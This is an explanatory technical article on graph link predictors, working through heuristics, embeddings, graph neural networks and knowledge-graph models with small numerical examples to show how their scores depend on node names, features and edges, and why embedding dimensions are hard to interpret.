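# Explaining how a graph link predictor uses its inputs

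## What is a link predictor, and what are its inputs?

A graph, or network, consists of nodes and edges that join pairs of nodes. In a social network, the nodes are people and the edges are friendships. In a graph of drugs, an edge joins two drugs if one changes the effect of the other. Records of these edges, also called links, are rarely complete, because some friendships have yet to form and nobody has tested every pair of drugs. Link prediction uses the recorded links to estimate which other pairs of nodes are linked or will be. A link predictor is a model that takes two nodes and returns a score for the link between them.

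*The Link Prediction Problem for Social Networks* (Liben-Nowell and Kleinberg, 2004) gives an early formal statement of the task. It tests methods that use physicists' co-authorships from 1994 to 1996 to predict which new pairs would write together from 1997 to 1999. Random guesses were right between 0.15% and 0.48% of the time, depending on the field, and several methods did 40 to 50 times better. Most of those methods' predictions were still wrong. Many collaborations begin for reasons that the network doesn't record, such as a change of employer.

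A service that suggests friends takes one user at a time, scores that user against many candidates, and shows those with the highest scores. For the drug case, a standard benchmark is a graph named ogbl-ddi. *Flashlight* (Wang, Hooi and colleagues, 2022) reports that it has 4,267 nodes and 1,334,889 edges, so about one in seven of all possible pairs are connected. The benchmark records only which pairs of drugs interact and contains no description of the drugs, which limits what an explanation can refer to.

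### The families of predictor

The simplest predictor counts common neighbours, which for two users means the friends they share. Write A(u, w) = 1 if nodes u and w have an edge and 0 if they do not. Then

score(u, v) = Σ A(u, w) · A(v, w), summed over all nodes w.

Each product is 1 only when w has an edge to both u and v. Liben-Nowell and Kleinberg point out that this sum is the dot product of two rows of the adjacency matrix, the table of zeros and ones that records the graph's edges. The Adamic-Adar refinement replaces each 1 in the sum with 1/log(number of neighbours of w), so a shared neighbour with two neighbours in total adds about 1.44 and one with a hundred adds about 0.22.

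Formulas of this kind, usually called heuristics, are based on an assumption about why links form. The assumption that shared neighbours make a link likely may hold for friendships, but Zhang and Chen (2018) note in *Link Prediction Based on Graph Neural Networks* that it fails for proteins, because two with many common neighbours are less likely to interact. Still, *A Theoretical Perspective on Link Prediction Heuristics* (2026) cites work from 2021 in which heuristics sometimes beat neural models by large margins.

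Embedding methods drop the fixed formula. They store a list of numbers z(u) for every node, typically between a dozen and a few hundred, and compare two nodes by the dot product of their lists:

score(u, v) = z(u) · z(v) = z₁(u)z₁(v) + z₂(u)z₂(v) + …

Matrix factorisation fits the embeddings so that their dot products match the adjacency matrix as closely as possible. DeepWalk takes random walks through the graph and treats them as sentences whose words are nodes, so nodes that occur near each other on walks get similar embeddings. After training, the predictor computes scores from the stored embeddings without using the graph.

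A graph neural network computes the embedding afresh from the node's surroundings. The standard small example is the graph auto-encoder of Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Variational Graph Auto-Encoders*. It has an encoder, which produces the embeddings Z of all nodes, and a dot-product decoder, which turns two of them into a probability:

Z = Â ReLU(Â X W₀) W₁, and p(u, v) = σ(z(u) · z(v)).

Here X holds one row of features per node, for example which words occur in a paper. W₀ and W₁ are matrices of trained weights, ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, and σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. Â is the adjacency matrix with an edge added from every node to itself and each entry divided by the square root of the product of the two nodes' degrees (their numbers of neighbours). Multiplying by Â replaces each node's row with a weighted sum of its own row and its neighbours' rows, which is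 called message passing. The formula does this twice, so features from two steps away reach the embedding. Kipf and Welling used 32 numbers per node after the first round and 16 in the final embedding.

Many recent models replace the dot product with a decoder that multiplies the two embeddings entry by entry and passes the result through an additional small neural network. With this change alone, Wang and colleagues raised one graph neural network's Hits@20 on the drug graph from 13.8 to 37.1. Hits@20 is the percentage of held-out edges that score above the 20th-highest-scoring edge in a set of non-edges. The dot product is still used partly because it is fast enough for a service to find the best matches among millions of candidates in a few milliseconds.

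If the encoder embeds each node separately, neither decoder can distinguish two nodes that are in symmetrical positions and have the same features or none. Both nodes get the same embedding, and so the same score with any third node, even if one is next to that node and the other is far away. Zhang and Chen's SEAL method addresses this by extracting the subgraph around each candidate pair, labeling every node in it by its position relative to the pair, and having the network score the subgraph as a whole.

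Knowledge graphs need one more ingredient, because their edges carry names. Sun, Song and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on GNN-based Link Prediction*, define such a graph as a set of triples, each made of two entities and the relation between them, as in (aspirin, treats, headache). Knowledge-graph embeddings store a vector e for every entity and a vector r for every relation. Two classic models combine them as follows:

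TransE: score(s, r, o) = −‖e(s) + r − e(o)‖

DistMult: score(s, r, o) = Σ eₖ(s) · rₖ · eₖ(o), summed over the dimensions k.

TransE represents a relation as a displacement, so a fact scores well if the subject's vector plus the relation's vector lands near the object's. DistMult takes a dot product of the subject's and object's vectors in which the relation sets the weight of each dimension. If every weight is 1, this is the dot-product decoder above. Swapping subject and object doesn't change a DistMult score, which suits a symmetric relation like "interacts with" but not a directional one like "treats".

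*Plain Transformers are Surprisingly Powerful Link Predictors* (Truong, Song and colleagues, 2026) reports that graph neural networks are the usual choice for link prediction, and that the strongest of them add neighbour counts or a learned vector for each node. The paper introduces a Transformer, the architecture behind large language models, that takes as input a sampled part of the graph around each pair of nodes. This model rivals those networks and leads on some large benchmarks, but it does less well on small ones.

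### Training on edges and sampled non-edges

Common-neighbour counting needs no training. The other families have parameters, and developers usually fit them by treating the task as classification, with observed edges as positive examples and pairs without an edge as negative ones. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Reconsidering the Performance of GAE in Link Prediction*, give the usual loss:

L = −(1/N) [ Σ log p(u, v) over edges + Σ log(1 − p(u, v)) over non-edges ],

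where N is the number of examples. Lowering L pushes the scores of edges up and those of non-edges down. The non-edges have to be a sample, since a large citation benchmark with 2.9 million papers has more than four trillion pairs and only about 31 million edges. Ma and colleagues drew three non-edges for every edge; Li, Shomer and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Graph Neural Networks for Link Prediction*, drew one. For knowledge graphs, developers commonly make false facts by replacing the subject or object of a true one.

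A sampled non-edge is only a pair with no recorded link, and some of these pairs are links that the model should find. Leaving the held-out test edges out of the sample keeps them from being used as negatives, but it also leaks information about them to the model. *Statistical Guarantees for Link Prediction using Graph Neural Networks* (2024) reports that when this was done on an artificial graph with two communities, the network recovered almost perfectly the parameters that had generated the full graph, which should be impossible from a graph with edges missing. The sampled non-edges are therefore also a source of information for the model, although few people think of them as inputs.

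The choice of non-edges also affects how good a predictor looks. Li and colleagues found that almost none of the random non-edges in three common test sets have any shared neighbours, which makes them trivial to reject. They proposed harder non-edges that share a node with the true edge and look plausible by several heuristics. In the results that Truong and colleagues reproduce, a standard graph neural network trained on the same edges scores 84.85 on the large citation graph against random non-edges and 19.98 against the hard ones. (The score is the mean of 1 divided by the rank of the true edge, times 100.) A high benchmark score may therefore show little more than that the model can tell nearby pairs of nodes from distant ones.

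### Names, features and edges

People use "the input" of a link predictor to mean three different things: the names of the two nodes in question, the nodes' features, or the set of observed edges. Zhang and Chen similarly distinguish explicit, structural and latent features, but the model learns the latent features. For these, the analyst supplies only a node's name, which the model uses to look up a row of stored numbers.

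| Predictor | Names | Features | Edges when scoring | Edges as training labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common neighbours | only to locate the pair | no | yes | no training |
| Node embeddings with dot product | yes | no | no | yes, directly or through random walks |
| Graph neural network with features | only to locate the pair | yes | yes | yes |
| Graph neural network without features | yes | no | yes | yes |
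| TransE, DistMult | yes, with the relation's name | no | no | yes |

In principle, we can easily test whether a link predictor depends on identifiers by shuffling them across the whole graph while keeping each person's edges and features the same. The common-neighbour count for any two people doesn't change, and neither does the score from a network that uses only features and edges. A trained embedding model, however, will look up the wrong rows and produce meaningless scores. It also can't score links for a user who joined after training, because that user has no trained row.

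The fourth row of the table covers Kipf and Welling's model run without features. They replaced X with the identity matrix, which gives every node a 1 in its own column. Multiplying by W₀ then selects one row of weights per node, so W₀ is in effect an embedding table whose vectors the network passes along the edges.

How much each kind of input helps varies widely. Kipf and Welling found that features helped on all three of their citation graphs. On Pubmed, a collection of medical papers, features raised the chance that a true edge outscored a non-edge from 82.2% to 96.4%. Ma and colleagues compared a network given only raw features with one that also had a learned vector per node. On Citeseer, another citation graph, raw features alone scored higher, at 92.40 against 87.21. On the drug graph, where they had to give every drug the same constant in place of features, the network scored 2.01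 without learned vectors and 94.43 with them. The effect of an input can also depend on the model, even on a single dataset. On the citation graph Cora, features helped Kipf and Welling's network, but adding them lowered the score of Truong and colleagues' Transformer from 42.23 to 32.12. These two results use different measures and data splits, but they are still a reason to name the model when calling a feature important.

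The edges have a double role. In Kipf and Welling's set-up the same adjacency matrix enters the encoder and serves as the target that the decoder must reproduce, so each training edge is part of the input from which the model predicts that edge. A simplified case shows the effect. Give every node its own one-hot vector and let one layer of message passing add up the vectors of a node and its neighbours, without scaling. The dot product of two embeddings then counts the overlap of two neighbourhoods, where each node belongs to its own. If u and v already have an edge, both of them lie in the overlap, and the edge adds 2 to its own score. At test time the edge is absent and the bonus disappears. (Plain common-neighbour counting is immune, because A(u, v) never enters the sum.)

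*SUGER* (2022), a paper on recommending bundles of products, calls this label leakage and prevents it by deleting the edge between a user and a bundle before the model learns to predict that edge. *Transaction Categorization with Relational Deep Learning in QuickBooks* (2025), a paper on sorting bookkeeping entries, hides about 5% of the known links in each pass through the data, trains on those, and passes messages along the rest.

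After training, an edge can also be used as input even if it was never a training label. On one co-authorship benchmark, researchers customarily do this at test time by adding the validation edges, a set withheld for tuning, to the graph. The original paper on Neo-GNN, a network that uses common-neighbour information, left them out and reported a score of 57.52. Li and colleagues included them and got 66.13, and they attribute the gap to this difference.

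### Two kinds of account

A score can be explained in two ways. A mechanistic account describes how the model's parameters and intermediate values produce the score. An input-level account describes how the score depends on things the analyst can name (features, edges or training facts). Both explain the model's score, not why the link exists. For example, two people may become friends because they share an office, but if the predictor only counts common friends, the office belongs in neither account.

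For common-neighbour counting, the mechanism and the input-level account coincide. The mechanism goes through all nodes and adds 1 for each node that has an edge to both members of the pair. The input-level account is that each shared friend adds 1 to the score, which a user could check against a list of friends. However, a shared friend consists of two edges, and deleting either removes the whole point, so the point can't be credited to either edge alone. With the Adamic–Adar weights, the two accounts match slightly less closely, because the score for the original pair falls if a shared friend makes a new acquaintance elsewhere.

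When a link predictor scores a pair of nodes with a dot product of stored embeddings, explaining how it computes the score is different from explaining how the score depends on the observed edges. The computation is still short, perhaps sixteen multiplications and a sum, and an analyst can inspect every number in it. But none of those numbers corresponds to a particular friend, feature or edge. The observed edges shaped the score during training, through many small adjustments that also involved other nodes and a random sample of non-edges. To find out how one friendship affected the score, an analyst would need to know what the stored numbers would have been without it, which can't be read from the sixteen products.

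## What does the full mechanism of a tiny link predictor look like?

A predictor with one round of message passing uses the observed edges every time it computes a score, unlike a model that only looks up stored embeddings. A very small predictor of this kind is simple enough to work through by hand.

Take five nodes, u, v, p, q and r. Node u has edges to p and q, and node v has edges to q and r. The model stores a vector w for every node, and three of these vectors matter here:

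w_p = (1, 0), w_q = (0.6, 0.8), w_r = (0, 1).

Each has length 1. Training would normally set these numbers, but for the example any will do. The encoder adds up the vectors of a node's neighbours, and the decoder takes the dot product of the two sums:

h(u) = w_p + w_q = (1.6, 0.8)

h(v) = w_q + w_r = (0.6, 1.8)

score(u, v) = 1.6 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 1.8 = 0.96 + 1.44 = 2.4.

If the model then applies σ, the score becomes a probability of about 0.92. The vectors stored for u and v do not affect the score, because neither node is a neighbour of u or v.

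This is a complete mechanistic account, but its two products, 0.96 and 1.44, belong to the two dimensions of the embedding, and each of them mixes all four edges. (Rotating all the vectors together would change the split and leave the score at 2.4.) To see the neighbours separately, multiply out the brackets in (w_p + w_q) · (w_q + w_r). In general,

score(u, v) = Σ w_i · w_j, summed over every neighbour i of u and every neighbour j of v.

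The example has two neighbours on each side, so there are four terms:

| | q, as a neighbour of v | r, as a neighbour of v |
|---|---|---|
| p, as a neighbour of u | 0.6 | 0 |
| q, as a neighbour of u | 1.0 | 0.8 |

Pairing the shared neighbour q with itself contributes 1.0 to the score of 2.4. The other 1.4 comes from pairs of different nodes, p with q and q with r. A common-neighbour count would give a score of 1 because it doesn't include those pairs. As with a shared friend, each term needs two edges, so it can't be credited to either edge alone.

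### When the score is a count

The extra 1.4 would vanish if the stored vectors were mutually perpendicular, as one-hot vectors are. Each pair of different nodes would then add 0, and each shared neighbour would add 1. *DotHash* (Nunes, Heddes and colleagues, 2023) proves this for any two sets whose members have perpendicular unit vectors. The method stores one summed vector for each neighbourhood so that it can compare huge numbers of them quickly.

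A space of d dimensions has room for only d mutually perpendicular vectors. In the example, p and r use up both dimensions, so q has to overlap with at least one of them. To make all its node vectors mutually perpendicular, the drug graph would need 4,267 numbers per node, about 18 million in total.

With fewer dimensions than nodes, the nodes' vectors must overlap by some minimum amount. For n unit vectors in d dimensions, the squares of all n² dot products, including each vector's product with itself, add up to at least n²/d. For three vectors in two dimensions, the squared overlaps of the three pairs must therefore total at least 0.75. In the example, they total 0.36 + 0.64 + 0 = 1. If the 4,267 drugs had unit vectors of 16 numbers, the typical overlap between two drugs (the root mean square) would be at least 0.25.

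Nunes and colleagues accept the overlap and draw the vectors at random. The dot product of two sums then equals the number of common members on average, with a variance of

(1/d) · (|A||B| + |A∩B|² − 2|A∩B|),

where |A| and |B| are the sizes of the two neighbourhoods and |A∩B| is the number of nodes they share. Dong, Guo and Chawla (2023), in *Pure Message Passing Can Estimate Common Neighbor for Link Prediction*, prove the same result for a round of message passing that sums neighbours' vectors, which is the encoder of the worked example. They also show that if the encoder scales by degree, as Kipf and Welling's does, a shared neighbour counts for less the more neighbours it has.

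### Learned similarity or crowding

The other 1.4 may reflect something the model has learned about p, q and r, or it may be a by-product of fitting three vectors into two dimensions. If friends of p often become friends of q's friends, a well-trained model should give p and q similar vectors, and the 0.6 would be a reason to expect a link between u and v. If there is no such pattern, the 0.6 is noise caused by having only two dimensions.

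We can't settle this from the size of the 1.4, because chance alone could easily produce a score of 2.4. By the variance formula, random unit vectors in two dimensions would give this pair an average score of 1, with a standard deviation of about 1.2. Crowding can also lower a score. Three vectors at 120 degrees to one another have the smallest total overlap possible in two dimensions, and each pair has a dot product of −0.5. They would give u and v a score of −0.5, even though u and v share a neighbour.

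Researchers who study the inner workings of language models have the same problem. These models seem to represent far more features (recognisable properties of the input) than they have dimensions, which is called superposition. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025), an informal note from the AI company Anthropic, studies superposition in a network that compresses 100 features into 20 numbers and then reconstructs them. The effect of one feature on the reconstruction of another is the dot product of their vectors, as in the table above. Here we know the correct table in advance, because each feature should affect only its own reconstruction. The note calls the unwanted entries "interference weights".

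The note offers two definitions of interference weights. The first compares each observed weight with the weight the model would ideally have if it did not need to share dimensions. For the link predictor, this would mean replacing the stored vectors with a free coefficient for every pair of nodes, retraining, and checking whether the coefficient for p and q stays near 0.6. Under the second definition, a coefficient is interference if setting it to zero doesn't raise the loss.

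Zeroing a coefficient changes only the expanded formula, because it may be impossible to get the same effect by changing the stored vectors. For example, rotating w_q to (0, 1) removes its overlap with p but raises its overlap with r from 0.8 to 1.

Olah and colleagues also trained the network twice from different random starts. The real weights were clearly positive both times, but the interference weights in one run were unrelated to those in the other. An analyst could similarly retrain a link predictor several times and check which pairs of nodes keep their overlap.

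Separating the two kinds of weight by size alone is harder. In a second toy network, with 128 features in 16 dimensions and a more complicated task, real and interference weights overlapped in size, as they appear to do in language models. Discarding the small weights would lose some real ones and keep some interference weights. Testing each weight's effect on the loss is more reliable, but the number of weights to test grows with the square of the number of features. The note presents its results as preliminary, like findings shared at a lab meeting. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, still treats the separation as an open question for methods that decompose a model's weights directly.

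Some overlaps may also come from neither similarity nor crowding. In the 100-feature network the features occur independently, so an overlap between them can't be useful. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained a similar network to compress and reconstruct records of which of 10,000 words occur in passages from Wikipedia. Words that tend to occur together got overlapping vectors, so "December" in a passage helped the network reconstruct "Christmas". With 200 dimensions, words formed clear clusters by meaning. The clusters were weaker with 800 dimensions but came back when training penalised large weights.

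In their account, such overlaps are useful because the network is short of space. They show that in a linear network whose data vary in no more directions than the network has dimensions, the overlaps supply exactly the part of each feature that its own vector leaves out. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) similarly distinguishes incidental interference from structural interference, in which a model makes concepts overlap because they are related. So the tiny model could have an overlap because two dimensions are too few, and p and q could be the pair that overlaps, at 0.6, because their friends tend to meet. The same could plausibly be true of many link predictors, which have a few dozen dimensions for thousands of nodes, although Prieto and colleagues studied words rather than graphs.

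Evidence from graphs is mixed, so an analyst can't assume either answer for a new dataset. Dong and colleagues replaced the word features in some networks with random vectors of the same length, whose overlaps are only noise. On a graph of photography products that customers buy together, the network's Hits@50 rose from 28.1 to 46.8. They suggest that the original features overlapped too much for the network to learn the structure of the graph. On a co-authorship graph of computer scientists, the same replacement lowered the score from 66.0 to 51.7, which suggests that the overlap between authors' keywords was useful there.

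### How the formula grows

The worked example has four terms because u and v have two neighbours each. If u has 20 neighbours and v has 30, the sum has 600 terms. If they share five neighbours, five of the terms make up the common-neighbour count and the other 595 are overlaps between different nodes. Each overlap may be small, but together they can add up to more than the count. With random vectors of 16 numbers, the variance formula gives a standard deviation of about 6.2, which is more than the count of five. With 1,024 numbers, the length Dong and colleagues used for most of their experiments, the standard deviation falls to about 0.8.

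A second round of message passing replaces neighbours with two-step walks. Dong and colleagues show that the expected score then counts pairs of these walks, one from each node, that end at the same node. If every node has 20 neighbours, 400 such walks start from each node, so the expanded sum has 160,000 terms. Some terms concern the same pair of end nodes and can be merged, but the sum is still far too long to read.

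Features add another layer. Suppose that the model has no stored vector for each node and instead builds one from the words in a paper, as a model of the Cora citation graph might with that graph's 1,433 word features. Each word a has a trained vector m_a, and a node's vector is the sum of the vectors of its words. The score becomes

score(u, v) = Σ c_a(u) · c_b(v) · (m_a · m_b), summed over all words a and b,

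where c_a(u) is the number of u's neighbours that contain word a. The order of the two words doesn't affect m_a · m_b, so there are 1,433 × 1,434 / 2 = 1,027,461 distinct coefficients, about 1.03 million. If the word vectors have 16 numbers each, the model itself has only 22,928 parameters. The expanded formula describes the same function with about 45 times as many numbers. Most of them drop out for any one pair of papers, but if each neighbour contains 20 words, the pair with 20 and 30 neighbours still has 240,000 terms before merging.

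This would matter less if most of the coefficients could be dropped. Turner, Wu and Batson tested a comparable expansion on a trained one-layer language model in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (2026). Writing out a separate weight for each connection between the model's tokens (words or pieces of words), positions, features and outputs turned its 2.9 million parameters into about 331 million weights. They ranked these weights by how much each affects the model's output.

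Removing the least influential 70% raised the loss by only about 0.01 nats. The training loss, measured in the same unit, was about 3.3 at the end of training. However, about half of the weights they sampled helped the model on average. They estimate that keeping 90% of the total benefit would take 2.43% of the weights, or about 8 million, which is almost three times the number of parameters in the original model.

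A large coefficient was also not necessarily important. Of the weights that run directly from the token "IN" to the possible next tokens, the largest favours "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Whenever that weight affected the output, it made the prediction worse. Explaining a link predictor's score by its largest pair term could be a similar mistake, because that term may be noise that affected the loss too little for training to remove it.

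### Adding one nonlinearity

We could multiply out the brackets because every step so far, before the final σ, has been addition or multiplication. The σ matters little because it acts on the finished score and never changes which of two pairs ranks higher. But a nonlinearity inside the model can prevent this expansion.

Suppose the encoder subtracts 1 from each entry of the summed vector and then applies ReLU. The negative entries become 0, and the embeddings are

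h(u) = (0.6, 0) and h(v) = (0, 0.8),

and the score drops from 2.4 to 0. The edges and the stored vectors are the same as before and q is still a shared neighbour, but u now has a non-zero entry only in the first dimension and v only in the second.

If u gains another neighbour, s, with w_s = (0, 1), the original model adds 0.8 through q and 1.0 through r, whatever other neighbours u has. With the threshold, u's embedding becomes (0.6, 0.8) and the score rises to 0.64. This increase depends on s and q together, because neither alone exceeds the threshold of 1 in the second dimension. If u had no edge to q, adding s would leave the score at 0. There is no longer a fixed coefficient for s and r, or for any other pair.

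An analyst who knows which entries are above the threshold can multiply out the brackets again using only those entries. The result is exact for that pair, but only while the same entries stay active, and adding or deleting a single edge can change which ones are. An embedding of 16 numbers has 65,536 possible patterns of active and inactive entries.

The same thing happens when the nonlinearity is in the decoder. Wang and colleagues point out that a decoder with a small neural network is linear for a fixed set of active neurons, but that different pairs of nodes activate different neurons. Going back to the dot product can lower the score a lot, as on the drug graph, but the size of the drop varies. With the same encoder, it was 19.4 points on a large citation graph and only 1.9 on a co-authorship graph.

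Division causes similar trouble, and many models divide, for instance to take an average. *Evaluating Link Prediction Explanations for Graph Neural Networks* (Borile, Perotti and Panisson, 2023) contains a five-node example in which a node's embedding is its own features plus the average of its neighbours' features. The decoder takes the cosine of the angle between two embeddings. Node a has features (0.5, 0.5) and edges to x, y and z, whose features are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.5, 0.5). Node b has features (1, 0) and no edges.

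The score for a and b is 0.71, and deleting the edge from a to z doesn't change it, because z's features equal the average of x's and y's. But if the edge from a to y is deleted first, deleting the edge to z raises the score from 0.86 to 0.95. The effect of the edge to z therefore depends on whether the edge to y is present, even though this model has no thresholds.

### When a complete formula is short

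The tiny predictor can be written as two exact formulas. It computes the first, a dot product of two sums, which stays short however many neighbours the nodes have but combines the neighbours before multiplying. The second expands the dot product to keep the neighbours separate, but its length grows with the product of the two nodes' degrees. Both formulas give 2.4 and include the full mechanism, so an analyst who finds them unhelpful isn't missing part of it.

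Even with only four terms, the formula gives 0.6 for p and q without showing what, if anything, they have in common. To find out, an analyst has to look at the training data, the effect on the loss, or a second training run.

Adding dimensions makes the computation larger but can simplify the expanded formula. With few dimensions, the vectors can't all be perpendicular, so almost every pair of neighbours adds a term to the expanded formula. With as many dimensions as nodes, the vectors can all be perpendicular, and the score is then the number of shared neighbours. Dong and colleagues compromise by giving each of the nodes with the most neighbours its own dimension and having the other nodes share the remaining dimensions.

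The expanded formula can also become short if many nodes have the same vector. If all the nodes fall into three groups, with identical vectors within each group, the 600 terms reduce to six coefficients, one for each pair of groups (including each group with itself), along with the number of neighbours that u and v have in each group. An analyst could state this formula in a few lines and check it against the graph. It would work as an explanation if people recognised the groups, such as departments of a company or classes of drug. If the members of a group have only their vector in common, the formula is still shorter, but its coefficients are as hard to interpret as the 0.6.

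## Do the dimensions of an embedding mean anything?

The expanded formula separates the neighbours but leaves out the dimensions of the embedding. We could instead try to explain the tiny predictor by working out what each dimension means. If dimension 1 measured how sociable a person is, its contribution of 0.96 to the score of 2.4 would be a partial explanation. Dimension 2 would account for the other 1.44.

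However, this split depends on a choice of axes that has no effect on the score. Suppose we rotate all the stored vectors by 45 degrees, so that (x, y) becomes ((x − y)/√2, (x + y)/√2). The embeddings of u and v are sums of stored vectors, so they rotate too. To two decimal places, they become

h(u) = (0.57, 1.70) and h(v) = (−0.85, 1.70),

and the score is −0.48 + 2.88 = 2.4.

Dimension 1 now lowers the score. With other angles we could make its contribution anything from about −0.50 to 2.90, including zero.

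The same is true of any dot-product decoder. A rotation is a matrix R for which RᵀR is the identity, so

(R z(u)) · (R z(v)) = z(u)ᵀ RᵀR z(v) = z(u) · z(v).

When a link predictor scores pairs by dot product, rotating all the embeddings together changes neither the scores nor the training loss, so no amount of data can determine which set of axes is right. In Kipf and Welling's graph auto-encoder, for example, multiplying the last weight matrix by a rotation changes all 16 numbers in each node's embedding without changing any predictions.

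### Directions instead of dimensions

Suppose an analyst finds that older users of a social network have large values in dimension 1 of such a model. The stored numbers do show this pattern, but a rotated copy of the model makes the same predictions without it, so "dimension 1 encodes age" can't explain the predictions. The analyst can still make the weaker claim that older users lie further out along some direction in the embedding space. That direction rotates with the vectors and lines up with an axis only by accident.

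Rotation also preserves lengths, angles and distances. In the example, p and q keep their overlap of 0.6 whatever the angle of rotation. Subspaces are preserved in the same sense as directions. If the vectors of everyone in one department lie in a plane, they still lie in a plane after the rotation. Choosing axes by a rule, such as taking the directions in which the embeddings vary most, makes the axes reproducible but doesn't give them a meaning.

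Even angles can be arbitrary if the model has two tables of embeddings, as many recommenders do for users and films. For example, if two films have vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) and a user has vector (1, 0.5), the films score 1.5 and 0.5 for this user, and the cosine of the angle between the films is 0. Doubling the first number for every film and halving it for every user changes the films to (2, 1) and (2, −1) and the user to (0.5, 0.5). The scores stay the same, but the cosine between the films is now 0.6. Halving the films' first number and doubling the user's instead would make it −0.6.

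The penalty that keeps the numbers small determines whether training allows this rescaling. *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus, 2024) compares two common penalties for matrix factorisation. One applies to the product of the two tables, which rescaling doesn't change, so all rescaled versions are equally good solutions. The other applies to each table separately and leaves a solution unique up to rotation.

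With the first penalty, the cosines are arbitrary. If the model has as many dimensions as items, one of the equally good solutions gives a cosine of zero between any two different items. In a simulation with 20,000 users and 1,000 items in five clusters, three reasonable rescalings of one trained 50-dimensional model gave very different pictures of which items were alike. The second penalty gives unique cosines, but the paper leaves open whether they are the best measure of similarity.

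*In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (2026) replies that the training objective is at fault, and proves that requiring all embeddings to have length 1 removes the freedom to rescale. The disagreement is smaller than the title suggests, because Steck and colleagues also blame this freedom rather than the cosine itself, and one of their remedies is to train the model on cosines from the start.

### What can fix the axes

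The axes matter when a step in the computation treats the entries of a vector one at a time. The thresholded version of the tiny predictor gave u and v a score of 0. If we rotate the stored vectors by 45 degrees before applying the threshold, both embeddings become (0, 0.70) and the score is 0.49. Since rotation now changes the predictions, the training data can favour some axes over others. We can still renumber the dimensions without changing the predictions, as long as we also renumber the weights that use them. In Kipf and Welling's model, the axes matter for the 32 numbers that pass through ReLU but not for the 16 in the final embedding.

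DistMult generally has fixed axes without any threshold, because after a rotation most relations would need weights for pairs of dimensions, and the model only has weights for single ones. TransE has more freedom. We can rotate all its entity and relation vectors together, or shift every entity by the same amount, because the score depends only on the length of e(s) + r − e(o). (If a version of TransE measures length by adding up absolute values, rotation does change the score.)

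Training can also fix the axes. Rotation doesn't change a penalty on the sum of squares, but a penalty on the sum of absolute values favours axes on which most entries are zero. Requiring all entries to be non-negative also rules out most rotations. Some optimisers adjust each coordinate's step size separately, which may favour some axes even when the loss does not.

Fixed axes make it reasonable to ask what a dimension does, but the answer may not be anything a person could name.

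### The family-tree network

A small link predictor is the classic case in which people could name what some of the units did. Hinton (1986), in *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts*, trained a network on two family trees, one English and one Italian, each with 12 people and the same structure. The facts were triples such as (Victoria, has-husband, James). The network received the first person and the relationship and had to output the second person. Each person had a separate input unit, so no two people were more alike in the input than any other two.

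The network had hidden units between its input and output, and it learned their weights by back-propagation. After training, some of these units could be read as a person's nationality, generation and branch of the family, although the input contained none of these.

Such units help because everyone related to an English person in these trees is English, so nationality alone rules out 12 of the 24 possible answers. Generation narrows the answer further when combined with the relationship, since a husband is in the same generation as his wife and a father is in the one before his child's. Hinton calls such a rule a micro-inference and points out that each one is useful for many facts. He also suggests describing a unit by the set of people for whom it is active, which avoids asking whether the network understands a word like "old". An analyst could check that description against a list of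 names.

The hidden units were logistic, so each converted its own total input to a number between 0 and 1, and the axes were therefore not free to rotate. The domain was also tiny, and Hinton knew from the trees which properties to look for. An analyst of a large social network has no such list of properties, and the final embeddings often go directly into a dot product.

### Giving the dimensions a meaning

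Later methods are designed to produce readable dimensions. *DINE* (Piaggesi, Khosla and colleagues, 2023) aims for dimensions that match communities, which are groups of nodes with many edges among themselves. It assigns an edge to a dimension if that dimension adds more to the dot product than the other dimensions do on average. The edges assigned to a dimension form a subgraph that serves as its explanation.

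These explanations were tested by comparing the subgraphs with communities found by a standard algorithm. The F1 score measured how well they matched, combining the share of a subgraph's edges that belong to the community with the share of the community's edges that the subgraph contains. A perfect match scores 1. The scores were averaged over the best-matching dimensions that together covered 90% of the edges.

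The dimensions of DeepWalk, the random-walk method, scored between 0.42 and 0.50 on five graphs. DeepWalk's embeddings could still encode the communities along other directions, because their axes are arbitrary. DINE takes the finished embeddings and trains a small network to reconstruct them from a new layer, whose entries lie between 0 and 1. One penalty pushes the new dimensions to cover different parts of the graph, and another keeps any of them from going unused. The new dimensions scored between 0.59 and 0.66. DINE trains only on the embeddings, not the graph, so the embeddings must already have contained the information about communities.

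The effect on accuracy was mixed. On Pubmed, the chance that a true edge outscored a non-edge fell from 96.4% to 93.3%, while on Flickr, a social network, it rose from 65.6% to 75.9%. When Piaggesi and colleagues started from a graph auto-encoder instead of DeepWalk, the largest drop was from 86.9% to 82.0%, on a blogging network.

An F1 score of 0.6 is still a loose match. If precision and recall were both 0.6, four in ten of the edges credited to a dimension would lie outside its community. The explanation also describes the new embedding, so a developer would have to replace the original model to use the explanation.

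Shafi, Chatterjee and Eliassi-Rad (2024), in *Generating Human Understandable Explanations for Node Embeddings*, look for measurable properties of a node instead of communities. They use seven, including its degree and its clustering coefficient, which measures how many of its neighbours are linked to one another. Their method, XM, makes a table for each node with a row for every dimension and a column for every property. Each cell is the product of the node's values for that dimension and that property. During training, XM adds one penalty that pushes cells towards zero and another that pushes rows to differ.

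The paper measures clarity with the nuclear norm, the sum of a table's singular values, where lower is better. For one embedding method on a network of emails, XM reduced it from about 8 to 1.6. Across four embedding methods and six networks, link-prediction accuracy stayed within 2% of the original on average. The paper acknowledges this marginal loss, which developers can adjust by changing the strength of the penalties.

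It is less clear what these tables explain. Apart from a final rescaling, every row of a node's table is the same list of seven properties multiplied by a single number. A node with a high degree will have a large degree cell in any dimension where the node's own value is large, whether or not that dimension varies with degree across the graph. For the same reason, a lower nuclear norm mostly means smaller cells. In an example with a karate club's 34 members, degree stood out in dimensions 14 and 15, but Shafi and colleagues note that the dimensions aren't constant. To show that a dimension encodes degree, an analyst would have to compare its values with degree across many nodes.

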